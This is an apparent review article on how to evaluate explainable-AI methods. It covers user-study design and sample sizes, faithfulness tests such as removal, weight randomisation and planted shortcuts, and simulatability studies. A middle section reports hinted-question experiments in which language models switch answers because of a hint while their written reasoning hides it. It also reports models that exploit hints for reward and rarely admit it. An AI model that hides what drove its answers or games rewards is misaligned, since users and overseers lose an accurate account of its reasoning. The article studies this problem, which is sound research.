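| The case and the AI's answer | The effect of the answer without any explanation |
| The answer and a confidence score | Whether a single number helps as much as an explanation |
| The answer and an empty explanation | The effect of merely seeing something that looks like an explanation |
| The answer and the real explanation | The effect under test |

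The evaluator also needs to know how accurate the AI is on its own, which takes no extra effort to measure. *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design* (2021), a systematic review, recommends reporting this accuracy as the baseline for any claim about a doctor and an AI working together.

Researchers most easily forget the comparison group that receives an empty explanation. This explanation should match the real one in length and style but carry no information about the model. It could be a sentence such as "The scan matched the pattern for high-grade tumours" or, in a test of heat maps, a patch of colour that software places over the tumour without using the network. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted placebo explanations about as much as genuine ones. Without this group, a researcher could credit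 the method with an effect that any official-looking text would have had.

The confidence score belongs in the study because it is easy to produce and does a similar job. Jin, Li and Hamarneh point out that plausibility is a kind of uncertainty estimate when it tracks correctness. They expect an explanation to add the context and source of the doubt, which a number alone cannot give, but that is a hypothesis for the study to test.

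The study should also measure confidence and accuracy separately. The trust and clarity ratings that Filvantorkaman and colleagues collected from radiologists do not measure accuracy. A better design records each participant's decision and confidence in every case, then compares confidence in right decisions with confidence in wrong ones. If an explanation raises both equally, it has made people more confident without improving their judgment.

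When there are only two possible answers, participants should say whether they accept the AI's suggestion, since giving the same answer as the AI doesn't show that they accepted it. Jin, Li and Hamarneh suggest recording how likely participants think each option is, both before and after they see the explanation. This also shows when a doctor becomes less sure without changing their answer.

The choice of cases matters too. A network that is right 89% of the time makes about three errors in 25 scans, so each neurosurgeon would have only about three chances to catch a mistake. The evaluator can include extra errors to get more data, but participants who see many errors may become more suspicious of every answer than they would be in the clinic. A sound report gives the proportion of errors both in the study and in normal use.

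### How many judgments a study needs

Explanations may bring small gains, and small gains take very large studies to detect. For two groups of equal size, the number of independent judgments that each group needs is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of correct judgments without and with the explanation. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

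In one experiment on predicting a model's answers, the rates were 61.4% and 63.4%. The bracket is 0.237 + 0.232 = 0.469, the squared difference is 0.0004, and n is about 9,200 judgments per group. For a ten-point rise, from 61.4% to 71.4%, n is about 350. A gap five times as wide needs roughly 1/25 as many judgments because the difference is squared.

A small study can miss a real effect. With 350 judgments per group, a researcher would detect the two-point gain less than one time in ten, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be compatible with a modest benefit, a modest harm or no effect.

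A study can need fewer participants if researchers compare judgments made with and without the explanation in matched pairs, such as the same person judging the same case both ways. Only pairs in which the two judgments differ provide information about the effect. If the explanation turns 11% of judgments from wrong to right and 9% from right to wrong, the net gain is still two points, but the study needs only about 3,900 pairs. For a ten-point gain with the same 20% of judgments changing, about 150 pairs are enough.

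Testing the same people with and without explanations can bias the results, because people remember a scan they have just seen and may learn something from an explanation that helps them later without it. A common solution is to show each participant half the cases with explanations and half without, swap the halves for the other participants, and vary the order. Differences in skill between people then largely cancel out, and nobody sees a case twice.

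When each person sees only one condition, collecting several judgments per person increases the total number of judgments needed. Twenty judgments from one skilled doctor tend to be similar, so they provide less information than one judgment from each of 20 doctors. The usual correction multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person. With 20 judgments each and a modest ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The two-point study then needs about 18,000 judgments per group, or about 900 people instead of 460.

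Cases can be correlated in the same way. If every participant reads the same 25 scans, recruiting more participants makes the results for those 25 scans more precise but adds little information about scans in general.

### What researchers do at present

Few studies come near this standard. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database with a research librarian at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. The titles or abstracts of 253 suggested some human testing. After reading those papers, the team discarded 16 as off topic and counted 128 that had tested an explanation method with people, or 0.7% of the original total. The laboratory's own news article gives 126 rather than 128. Ashley Suh told the laboratory that the team had expected 30% or 40%.

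The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. The search looked for words such as "human" or "user" close to words such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but "study" was not on the list, so a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study" would not have been among the 253. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%.

Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to review a narrower sample of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It identified user studies in 11% of the papers, tests of faithfulness in 56% and new explanation methods in 77%. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The 11% estimate is approximate because the error rate, around 12%, is about as large as the estimate itself. Nauta and colleagues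 found user studies in 22% of papers from 2014 to 2020, but the two reviews used different conferences and definitions. Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample also excluded papers on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

Many existing tests would fail on the points above. Of the 128 papers with human testing, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited students to stand in for pilots or doctors. Suh and colleagues also found evaluations that only asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable, and others that compared it with an alternative containing grammatical or logical errors.

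In the survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same share compared explanations with expert knowledge, which is a plausibility test. Only four people (11.8%) had run a user study, and eight (23.5%) had either not evaluated faithfulness or taken it for granted. Yet about three quarters said explanation methods had helped them at least moderately. Both findings could be accurate, because a developer may get a useful debugging idea from an explanation that nobody has validated. But Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found the methods useful may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

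### Labels like those on medicines

Jin, Li and Hamarneh want developers to test and label explanation tools the way drug companies do with medicines. Before release, a developer would have to test whether the explanations are faithful and how many are misleading. The developer would also need separate evidence for each claim that the tool serves a particular goal, such as verifying answers or detecting bias. The label would list, for users, what the tool is suited to, how it performed, and which common goals it failed to meet or was not tested for.

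Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and labels for explanation methods may need to be just as specific. Jin, Li and Hamarneh compared twelve methods on the glioma networks and on networks that classify knee injuries from MRI, and found only a moderate correlation between the two sets of plausibility scores. The knee networks were less accurate, at about 70%, which may explain part of the difference. If results carry over this poorly, a general claim that "occlusion is a reliable method" has little value, and the label has to name the model and the task as well as the method.

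A label could stop a hospital from assuming that a heat map tested for overlap with tumours will also help doctors catch errors. It would help an individual doctor less, because the doctor has to remember the warning when a convincing heat map appears beside a wrong answer. Medicine also has regulators who can refuse to license a drug, but the proposal does not include a body that could refuse to approve an explanation.

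### Certifying answers instead of explaining them

Afroogh and colleagues use the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol safely for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical trials showed that it works. On this view, AI systems should be accepted on the same basis. Qualified experts would test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and users would rely on the certified system as patients rely on their doctors.

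Their criticism is narrower than the title suggests. They object to explanations that a separate method produces after the fact to win end users' trust. They accept models that people can understand directly, and they want research on the inner workings of networks to continue.

One of their arguments is a logical objection to explanation methods, which often imitate the network with a simpler model. If the imitation is complete, the network was never a black box. If it is incomplete, someone must explain the gap between the two with a third model, whose gap needs a fourth, and so on. The second half of this argument is too strong. A street map leaves out most of the city, but drivers don't need another map to explain the omissions as long as they know how often relying on it leads to mistakes. Testing can measure this for an explanation method.

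Their practical argument is stronger, since certification doesn't require users to understand the system and measures what patients care about. But a certificate describes average performance. A surgeon who knows that the network grades 89% of gliomas correctly still doesn't know whether it graded this patient's correctly. Having an expert check every output would solve this, but it would require much of the work that the AI was supposed to save. A certificate also gives a defendant no grounds for contesting a bail decision, and a network that relies on a scanner's quirk could pass every test at the hospital where it was trained.

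Moshkovitz and colleagues have similar complaints about the field but want to reform it. Under their checklist, a research paper should define the explanation's purpose precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, show a real use and evaluate the explanation with its intended users. They argue that most explanation methods have never been fairly tested, which is different from saying that they cannot work. The surveys of practice fit their account better, since researchers rarely test these methods on people and so have little evidence that they fail everywhere.

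*Evidence-Bound Reasoning* (2026) combines explanation with verification in a system for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model breaks each written explanation into single claims, and a rule-based checker compares every claim with the evidence recorded for that patient. The researchers tested the checker by feeding it corrupted claims and by deliberately making the predictions worse. The explanation serves only to communicate, and the system's reliability depends on the checks. The checks cover the explanation's claims about the patient, but not how the network reached its answer.

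## Testing whether an explanation reflects what the model did

A developer who sees a heat map highlighting the snow needs to know whether the classifier really uses the snow before collecting thousands of new husky photographs. Nobody can look up the classifier's reasons, so evaluators test explanations indirectly. They remove what the explanation highlights, scramble the model, or build in a known cause, then check whether the explanation fits the result. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the automatic measures they reviewed into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

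### Removing what the explanation highlights

If an explanation has picked out the words behind an answer, deleting those words should weaken the answer, and keeping only those words should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, turned this idea into two measures:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

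sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the highlighted words alone

Suppose a classifier gives 0.90 confidence that a film review is negative, and the explanation highlights "dull" and "a waste of two hours". Removing those words lowers the confidence to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. Keeping only those words gives a confidence of 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.10. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, even though the name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better.

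An explanation that highlighted the whole review would get a perfect sufficiency score, because nothing is missing, and usually a good comprehensiveness score, because nothing is left. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fixed the amount of text. They took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words by score and averaged the results, then did the same with random scores for comparison. On film reviews they got these figures:

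| Source of the word scores | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (weights the network assigns to words as it reads) | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient (sensitivity of the output to each word) | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Ranking the three real methods by agreement with people gives the reverse of ranking them by comprehensiveness. An evaluator who chose by plausibility would have picked attention, which came last of the three on comprehensiveness. The pattern didn't hold on a dataset of short sentence pairs, where LIME came first on all three measures.

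A faithful explanation can also get a low comprehensiveness score. If a review contains both "dull" and "boring", deleting "dull" may barely change the classifier's confidence, even though the classifier used the word. Removal tests work best when each word contributes independently, which words rarely do.

A more serious problem is that deletion creates inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. When the model's confidence falls, the cause could be the missing evidence or the oddness of a sentence with missing words. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes images with covered patches as outlier-like, and covers patches with a blurred copy of the same image to stay closer to normal photographs. Another remedy is to retrain the model on the reduced inputs, but that requires a training run for every amount removed,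 and the retrained model is no longer the one the explanation describes.

These tests work even less well on language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may still label a text as positive after an evaluator deletes every word that expresses a sentiment, because it can fall back on what it learned in training. It may also refuse to answer a garbled question, and a missing comma can change its answer. They suggest treating an unchanged answer as evidence against an explanation that attributed the answer to the deleted words. That is reasonable if the evaluator deleted every word that could have led to the same answer.

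### Scrambling the network

A heat map that describes what a network has learned should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by randomizing a trained network's weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and comparing the heat map after each step with the original.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained network. Guided backpropagation can therefore produce a neat outline of a bird for a network that has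 learned nothing about birds.

The researchers also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images these networks did no better than guessing. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in the image. With some other methods the maps changed a lot by numerical measures, but a person looking at them could easily have missed the change.

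Nauta and colleagues call passing the randomisation check necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, and later work questions whether it is even necessary. Binder and colleagues showed that a map of random noise gets an excellent score because it never resembles the previous map. They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake unhighlighted both before and after randomisation. In their tests, guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation check, clearly beat plain gradients when the researchers covered the highlighted regions and measured the effect.

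*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the task. When the researchers built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. So a failure on someone else's photographs is a reason to run the check on one's own network, using images that contain more to outline than the relevant object. A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights. GradCAM passed in 2018, yet on the glioma networks the appearance of its maps was a poor guide to the quality of the answers.

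### Planting a known cause

Evaluators can be most certain of a model's reason for a prediction when they have trained the model to rely on a feature they chose. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this with classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive or whether a comment is toxic. They copied some of the texts, inserted invented symbols and set the labels according to the symbols, regardless of the rest of the text. The copies increased the training data by 20%.

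They then checked that the trained model used the symbols. On new texts where only the symbol predicted the label, this model was right at least 99.7% of the time, while a model trained on the original data was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. A faithful explanation of the first model's answers must therefore rank the symbols highest. The researchers measured precision, the share of top-ranked words that were planted symbols.

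The results varied a great deal with the model and with small details of the method. Scoring words by the size of the gradient had a precision of at least 0.99 on seven of nine datasets for BERT, a language model, but only about 0.5 on six of the nine for an older type of network. Multiplying the gradient by the input identified a single symbol perfectly in the older network, but precision fell to 0.35 on long reviews when the label depended on two symbols together. Averaging BERT's gradients instead of measuring their size cut precision to between 0.34 and 0.46.

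LIME works by hiding words, so its explanations can reflect how the model handles unfamiliar inputs. On one dataset, its precision was 0.88 when researchers replaced hidden words with a placeholder BERT had seen during fine-tuning, and 0.62 when they used one it had not. Removal tests also require choosing what replaces the removed words.

Passing this test shows that the method can find this kind of cause in this model. Bastings and colleagues left out causes that highlights can't show, such as how many words two sentences share, so a pass is little evidence that the method can find those. They also trained each model only once. Still, a hospital auditor could use the same approach by adding a small mark to the scans from one scanner, training a copy of the network and checking whether the heat maps highlight the mark.

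### Hinting at the answer

An evaluator can plant a cause for a language model's answer without training the model, by writing the cause into the question. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They added features to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and models of the time, including GPT-3.5, often followed the suggestion while writing step-by-step reasoning that never mentioned it.

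*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) includes a multiple-choice question about which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly answers "Mississippian", but switches to B, "Hohokam", when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. In one response, the model writes that Mississippian fits best but defers to the professor. In another, it simply states that the Hohokam were the temple-mound builders, which is a more convincing explanation but hides the reason for the answer.

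The test has four steps:

1. Ask the question without the hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with the hint.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the one in the hint.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether the reasoning describes the hint's influence.

The score is the share of the kept cases in which the reasoning does so. For the professor's hint, Chua and Evans measured 59% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to write long chains of thought before it answers, and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. R1's score fell to 25% when the hint was a black square beside one option. The score was near zero for every model when a user replied only that the answer seemed wrong and asked if the model was sure.

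Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary chatbot training is part of the reason models leave out hints that influenced their answers. A rating model that sees only the response may rate a tidy argument above an admission that a professor's opinion influenced the answer. Chua and Evans couldn't use the real rating models, so they used GPT-4o as a substitute, and it rated the responses that left out the hint higher.

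*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Across five kinds of written hint, the rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. Models mentioned a hint about a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but mentioned a hint that they had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

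DeepSeek-R1 has now gone through the test in three studies, with very different results.

| Study | Hints | How often R1's reasoning mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | A professor's opinion | 59% |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), as Young reports | Six kinds | 39% |
| Young | Five kinds, worded more openly | 74.8% |

Chen and colleagues also measured 25% faithfulness for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young attributes the gap on R1 to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more generous judge. The way responses are judged can by itself change the result substantially. Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 responses in three ways. A keyword search gave 74.4%, keywords followed by a panel of three language models gave 82.6%, and a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B,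 the scores from the panel method and the single judge differed by about 30 percentage points.

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a mention. A response may name the professor only at the end, to note that the professor agrees. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore has its judge separate four outcomes: the hint drove the answer, the model used the hint only to check an answer it had already reached, the model noted the hint but answered differently, or the model ignored the hint. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints, on open-ended questions that the model gets right without them. On a question with four options, an answer that changes at random will match the hint about one time in three. Such chance matches are rare when the model has to produce the answer itself.

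The result also depends on whether the evaluator checks the model's reasoning or its final answer. Using keywords, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young's conclusion that the models systematically suppress the information goes further than the evidence, because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a one-line answer leaves little room to mention the hint. Whatever the cause, a person who reads only the final answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

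### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hinted-question test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. An explanation can leave out a cause and still be accurate about the rest, and any short text has to omit most of what happens inside a language model. They also consider the test close to a plausibility test, because the evaluator decides in advance which cause the explanation must name.

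Researchers took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and put them through two other tests. One replaces the whole chain with an ellipsis, and the other trains the model to forget a single step. A chain passes if the model's answer changes. Many of the chains passed. For Llama-3.2-3B, up to 60% passed the ellipsis test, and at least half of those the researchers could assess passed the forgetting test.

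They also sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one in k would mention the hint. For the small model Gemma-3-4B and the professor's hint, this reached almost 90% at k = 16. The researchers took this rise as a sign that the models can report the hint but often leave it out for lack of space. However, much of the rise comes simply from sampling more responses. If each response has a 15% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or about 93%, but a user normally reads only one response. The researchers also argue that the growth isn't random because the curves for the other hints stayed nearly flat, but a mention rate close to zero per response would also give a flat curve.

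Zaman and Srivastava's causal analysis is more persuasive. It splits the hint's effect into a part that acts directly on the answer and a part that passes through the written reasoning. In an invented example, the probability of "Hohokam" is 0.05 with the plain question and its original reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.20. Leaving out the hint but using the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.35. For the professor's hint, they found an indirect effect above zero in every combination of three small models and three datasets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

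So the reasoning did affect the answer, but it still misled the reader about where the answer came from. Someone deciding whether to believe "Hohokam" needs to know about the professor more than anything else in the response, just as the defendant in the bail example needs to know about race. Misleading explanations also matter to developers. Young reports a finding by Chen and colleagues that when training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

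### Tests that disagree, and answers that vary

If the tests all measured the same property well, they would mostly agree. To find out which tests are reliable, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses pairs of explanations whose faithfulness is known. It edits one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy but not the second, so a good test should score it higher for the first.

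The researchers tested seven measures this way, including the ellipsis test and one based on how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's output. All seven often did no better than chance. This is partly because the scoring rule counts a tie as a failure, which penalises measures that give only a yes or a no. Measures with a graded score did better. In the main experiments, the researchers also made their edits in the prompt and used explanations they had written themselves, so the models may not have reasoned quite as intended. Even so, a developer who reports a single score from one of these measures has given very little evidence that an explanation is faithful.

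*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) examined a measure that scores reasoning as more faithful the more the model's output shifts when the reasoning is removed. Of two models whose faithfulness the researchers had compared by other means, the more faithful one shifted less, so the measure ranked them in the wrong order. The researchers concluded that the measure is unreliable by itself.

Language models can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and Herrewijnen and colleagues add that asking for an explanation may itself change the decision. Chua and Evans found that 1–5% of answers changed without a hint, so some of the changes counted against a model may have nothing to do with the hint. Young reduced this variation by having the model always pick its most likely next word, but this tests only one of the responses users might see.

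An evaluator could handle this better by asking each question 20 times with the hint and 20 times without it. If "Hohokam" comes up twice without the professor and 14 times with him, the hint accounts for about 12 of the 14, and at most about two of the responses that leave him out would have given that answer anyway. This takes 40 runs per question instead of two.

### When hints stop working

The hinted-question test works only if models follow the hint, because otherwise there is nothing to score. Chua and Evans used a professor's opinion as the hint because current models had become less sensitive to the user's. In Young's study, models followed hints 20% to 45% of the time on average, but moving the hinted answer to the first position changed only 186 answers in nearly 6,000 runs, or about 3%. That is within the range Chua and Evans saw with no hint, and Young left this hint out of the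 comparison. The 186 cases average about 16 for each of the 12 models, so a measured rate of 50% could reflect a true rate anywhere from roughly 25% to 75%.

The remaining cases are also unusual, because a strong model is most likely to follow a hint when it is unsure, and a professor's opinion is then a fair reason to change its answer. *CRoS* tests only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, which makes the remaining cases easier to interpret but leaves fewer of them.

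Another problem is that models may have learned the hints in training. Chua and Evans worried that the black-square hint had entered training data, so they repeated the test with a white square and got similar results. Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers may train models to mention toy hints, which would raise the score without making the models report the influences that matter in real use. Hints also tend to be wrong by design, which may inflate the score. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

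Evaluators can respond with harder questions and subtler hints, but each change makes new results harder to compare with old ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that the faithfulness rate depends on where and how the prompt delivers the hint. A score that rises from one year to the next may therefore reflect more honest reasoning, an easier hint or a model that has seen the test before.

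### Faithful and still not useful

Most goals in an evaluation plan require a faithful explanation, though a doctor who can check a rationale against the patient's notes may not need one. A developer who trusts an unfaithful heat map may fix the wrong fault, and an auditor who trusts one may clear a biased model.

A perfectly faithful explanation, such as a complete list of a network's weights, can be too detailed for anyone to use. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible to non-experts, and they propose having language models translate them into plain prose. The translation may drop a cause or invent one, so it also needs a faithfulness test. An evaluator could plant a known cause of the model's output, confirm that the technical explanation includes it, and check that the prose still mentions it.

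Faithfulness also does not depend on whether the answer is right. Suppose the reviewer was quoting another critic, and went on to say that the critic was wrong and the film was wonderful. The classifier still answers "negative" because of "dull" and "a waste of two hours". Comprehensiveness is still 0.60 and sufficiency 0.10, because neither formula uses the correct label. The highlights accurately show what the classifier relied on, but a reader who sees only those two phrases will probably agree with its wrong answer.

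## Testing whether an explanation helps people predict the model

Evaluators also need to check whether people learn anything from a faithful explanation, usually by asking them to predict the model's outputs. How well they can do this is called simulatability, a definition that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) traces to the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. For example, a developer who has learned from a heat map that a classifier relies on snow to identify wolves should expect it to label a husky on a ski slope "wolf". Predictions are scored against the model's answer even when that answer is wrong, so a developer who predicts "husky" is marked wrong if the model says "wolf".

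### The test step by step

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. One item ran like this:

1. The participant reads a question, whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4's answer, "no".
2. The participant reads an altered question, in which someone has modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of real pins, and predicts GPT-4's answer to it.
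3. The participant sees GPT-4's explanation of its first answer: Oscars and pins differ in purpose, shape and weight, and bowling would damage the Oscars.
4. The participant predicts the answer to the altered question again.
5. The evaluator compares both predictions with GPT-4's actual answer.

Over many items, the result is a single number:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

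The Oscars example shows why the gain may be small. The modification addresses shape and weight but not the objections about purpose and damage, and the explanation doesn't indicate which objection was decisive.

In counterfactual simulation, people predict a model's answers to altered inputs. In forward simulation, they study some of the model's answers and then predict its answers to new, unrelated inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested both in *Evaluating Explainable AI* and knew of no earlier study that had measured counterfactual simulation. In their forward test, participants studied 16 examples of a model's answers and predicted its answers to 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the answers to the same new inputs again.

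They also took two precautions against inflated scores. The model was right on half of the forward test items, so a participant who always predicted the correct answer would score 50%. Participants had to make a prediction for every item, because a method that explains only a few easy cases would otherwise score very well.

In this design, everyone first makes the predictions without explanations. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) criticises this order because people may do better in the second round from having studied the examples twice. Colin and colleagues removed this effect by giving each condition to a different group of people. Hong and Roth went back to having everyone predict without explanations first.

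### When the explanation gives away the answer

Suppose a heat map is always red when the classifier's answer is "wolf" and always blue when it is "husky". A participant who sees the map for a test photograph can predict the answer perfectly without learning anything about how the classifier works. Colin and colleagues use an imaginary method like this as an illustration, but real explanations reveal answers too. LIME's output includes a predicted probability, and many self-explanations end by stating the answer. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that showed people explanations for the same items on which they then had to predict the model's answers.

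Evaluators can prevent this in several ways, each with a drawback. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, people saw explanations for one set of examples and were tested on another, without being able to look back. Some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned. Colin and colleagues also hid the explanations during the test but let people look back at the training examples. Memory matters more for some explanations than for others. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two formats and found that people had more trouble recalling decision trees than reading them, and their forward predictions suffered. Their predictions did not show the same drop with lists of weights.

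In counterfactual simulation, participants can keep the explanation in view because it concerns a different input. But the instructions can still mislead them about which question the explanation addresses. Hong and Roth's written guidelines described it as the model's reasoning for the follow-up question, but on their sample screen it concerns the original question and ends "So the answer is no." A participant who took the guidelines literally would have copied that answer.

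### What the studies up to 2023 found

The largest of these studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), included four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the price a model would predict for apartments in New York. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the model's predictions.

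People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted it best. This is close to a best case, since they had the complete formula and could do the sum. People who saw all eight weights of the larger model predicted it worse than the groups who saw no weights.

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of neural networks, whose answers nobody can work out by hand. They gathered 2,166 predictions of the networks' answers from 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared LIME, a method that states a rule for the answer, a method that shows a similar training example, a method that edits the input until the answer changes, and a combination of all four.

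LIME raised people's accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, give or take about 9. The similar-example method raised accuracy on altered inputs by about 9.5 points, with a similar margin of error. No other result was statistically significant. The 20 comparisons came from grouping the same responses in two ways, and about one in 20 would reach significance by chance, so even the two positive results are weak evidence.

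Colin and colleagues got clearer results with pictures. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. Participants studied a classifier's answers in three short sessions, with or without heat maps, and after each session predicted its answers to new pictures without maps. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. After the last session, people who had trained with GradCAM heat maps predicted its answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had trained without maps.

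A control group saw maps made without the classifier, which marked whatever stood out in the picture. They scored 61.4%, so the gain came from the information in the GradCAM maps and not just from seeing a colourful map. Heat maps also helped, though less, with a classifier that sorted leaves into two plant families. None of the six methods helped people predict a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

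Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps fail on the foxes because they show which part of the image the classifier used but not which feature of that part. Highlighted snow under a husky is clear enough on its own, but a highlighted fox's ear leaves open whether the classifier responded to the ear's shape, size or colour. Across the three tasks, methods did worse when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The methods' faithfulness scores, based on removing the highlighted pixels, did not predict which methods helped people, and the most faithful methods were if anything slightly less helpful.

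Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the test to models' explanations of their own answers. When they asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, it answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is mostly Muslim, people there rarely eat pork, and a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't.

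The researchers generated up to ten altered questions per explanation and asked people which answers the explanation implied. If people can infer an answer to six of the ten questions and the model gives the inferred answer to five of those six, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83%. A second measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the questions people could answer, so it is higher when an explanation applies to more varied questions.

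On general-knowledge questions, the precision of explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged about 80%. As a check, the researchers made the models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. They did not measure how well people would have predicted without explanations, so the 80% is not a simulatability gain. It also excludes the roughly 40% of altered questions for which people found that the explanation implied no answer. Hase and Bansal's rule against skipping items was meant to prevent such exclusions from making a method look better than it is. Generality only partly makes up for the exclusions, because it measures how varied the answerable questions are, not how many there are.

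Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.02 between an explanation's precision and its plausibility ratings. Similarly, Hase and Bansal found no sign that participants predicted the model better when they gave an explanation a higher rating for how well it showed the model's reasons.

### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

Hong and Roth added the missing comparison to Chen and colleagues' test. Their 28 volunteers were university students, most of whom used language models frequently. They worked through 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered, each with seven altered versions. Language models wrote three of these, as in the earlier study. The other four changed the question in a controlled way, for example by swapping "all birds" for "some birds".

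When the volunteers saw the explanations, their average confidence that they could work out GPT-4's answer rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

| How the altered question was made | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
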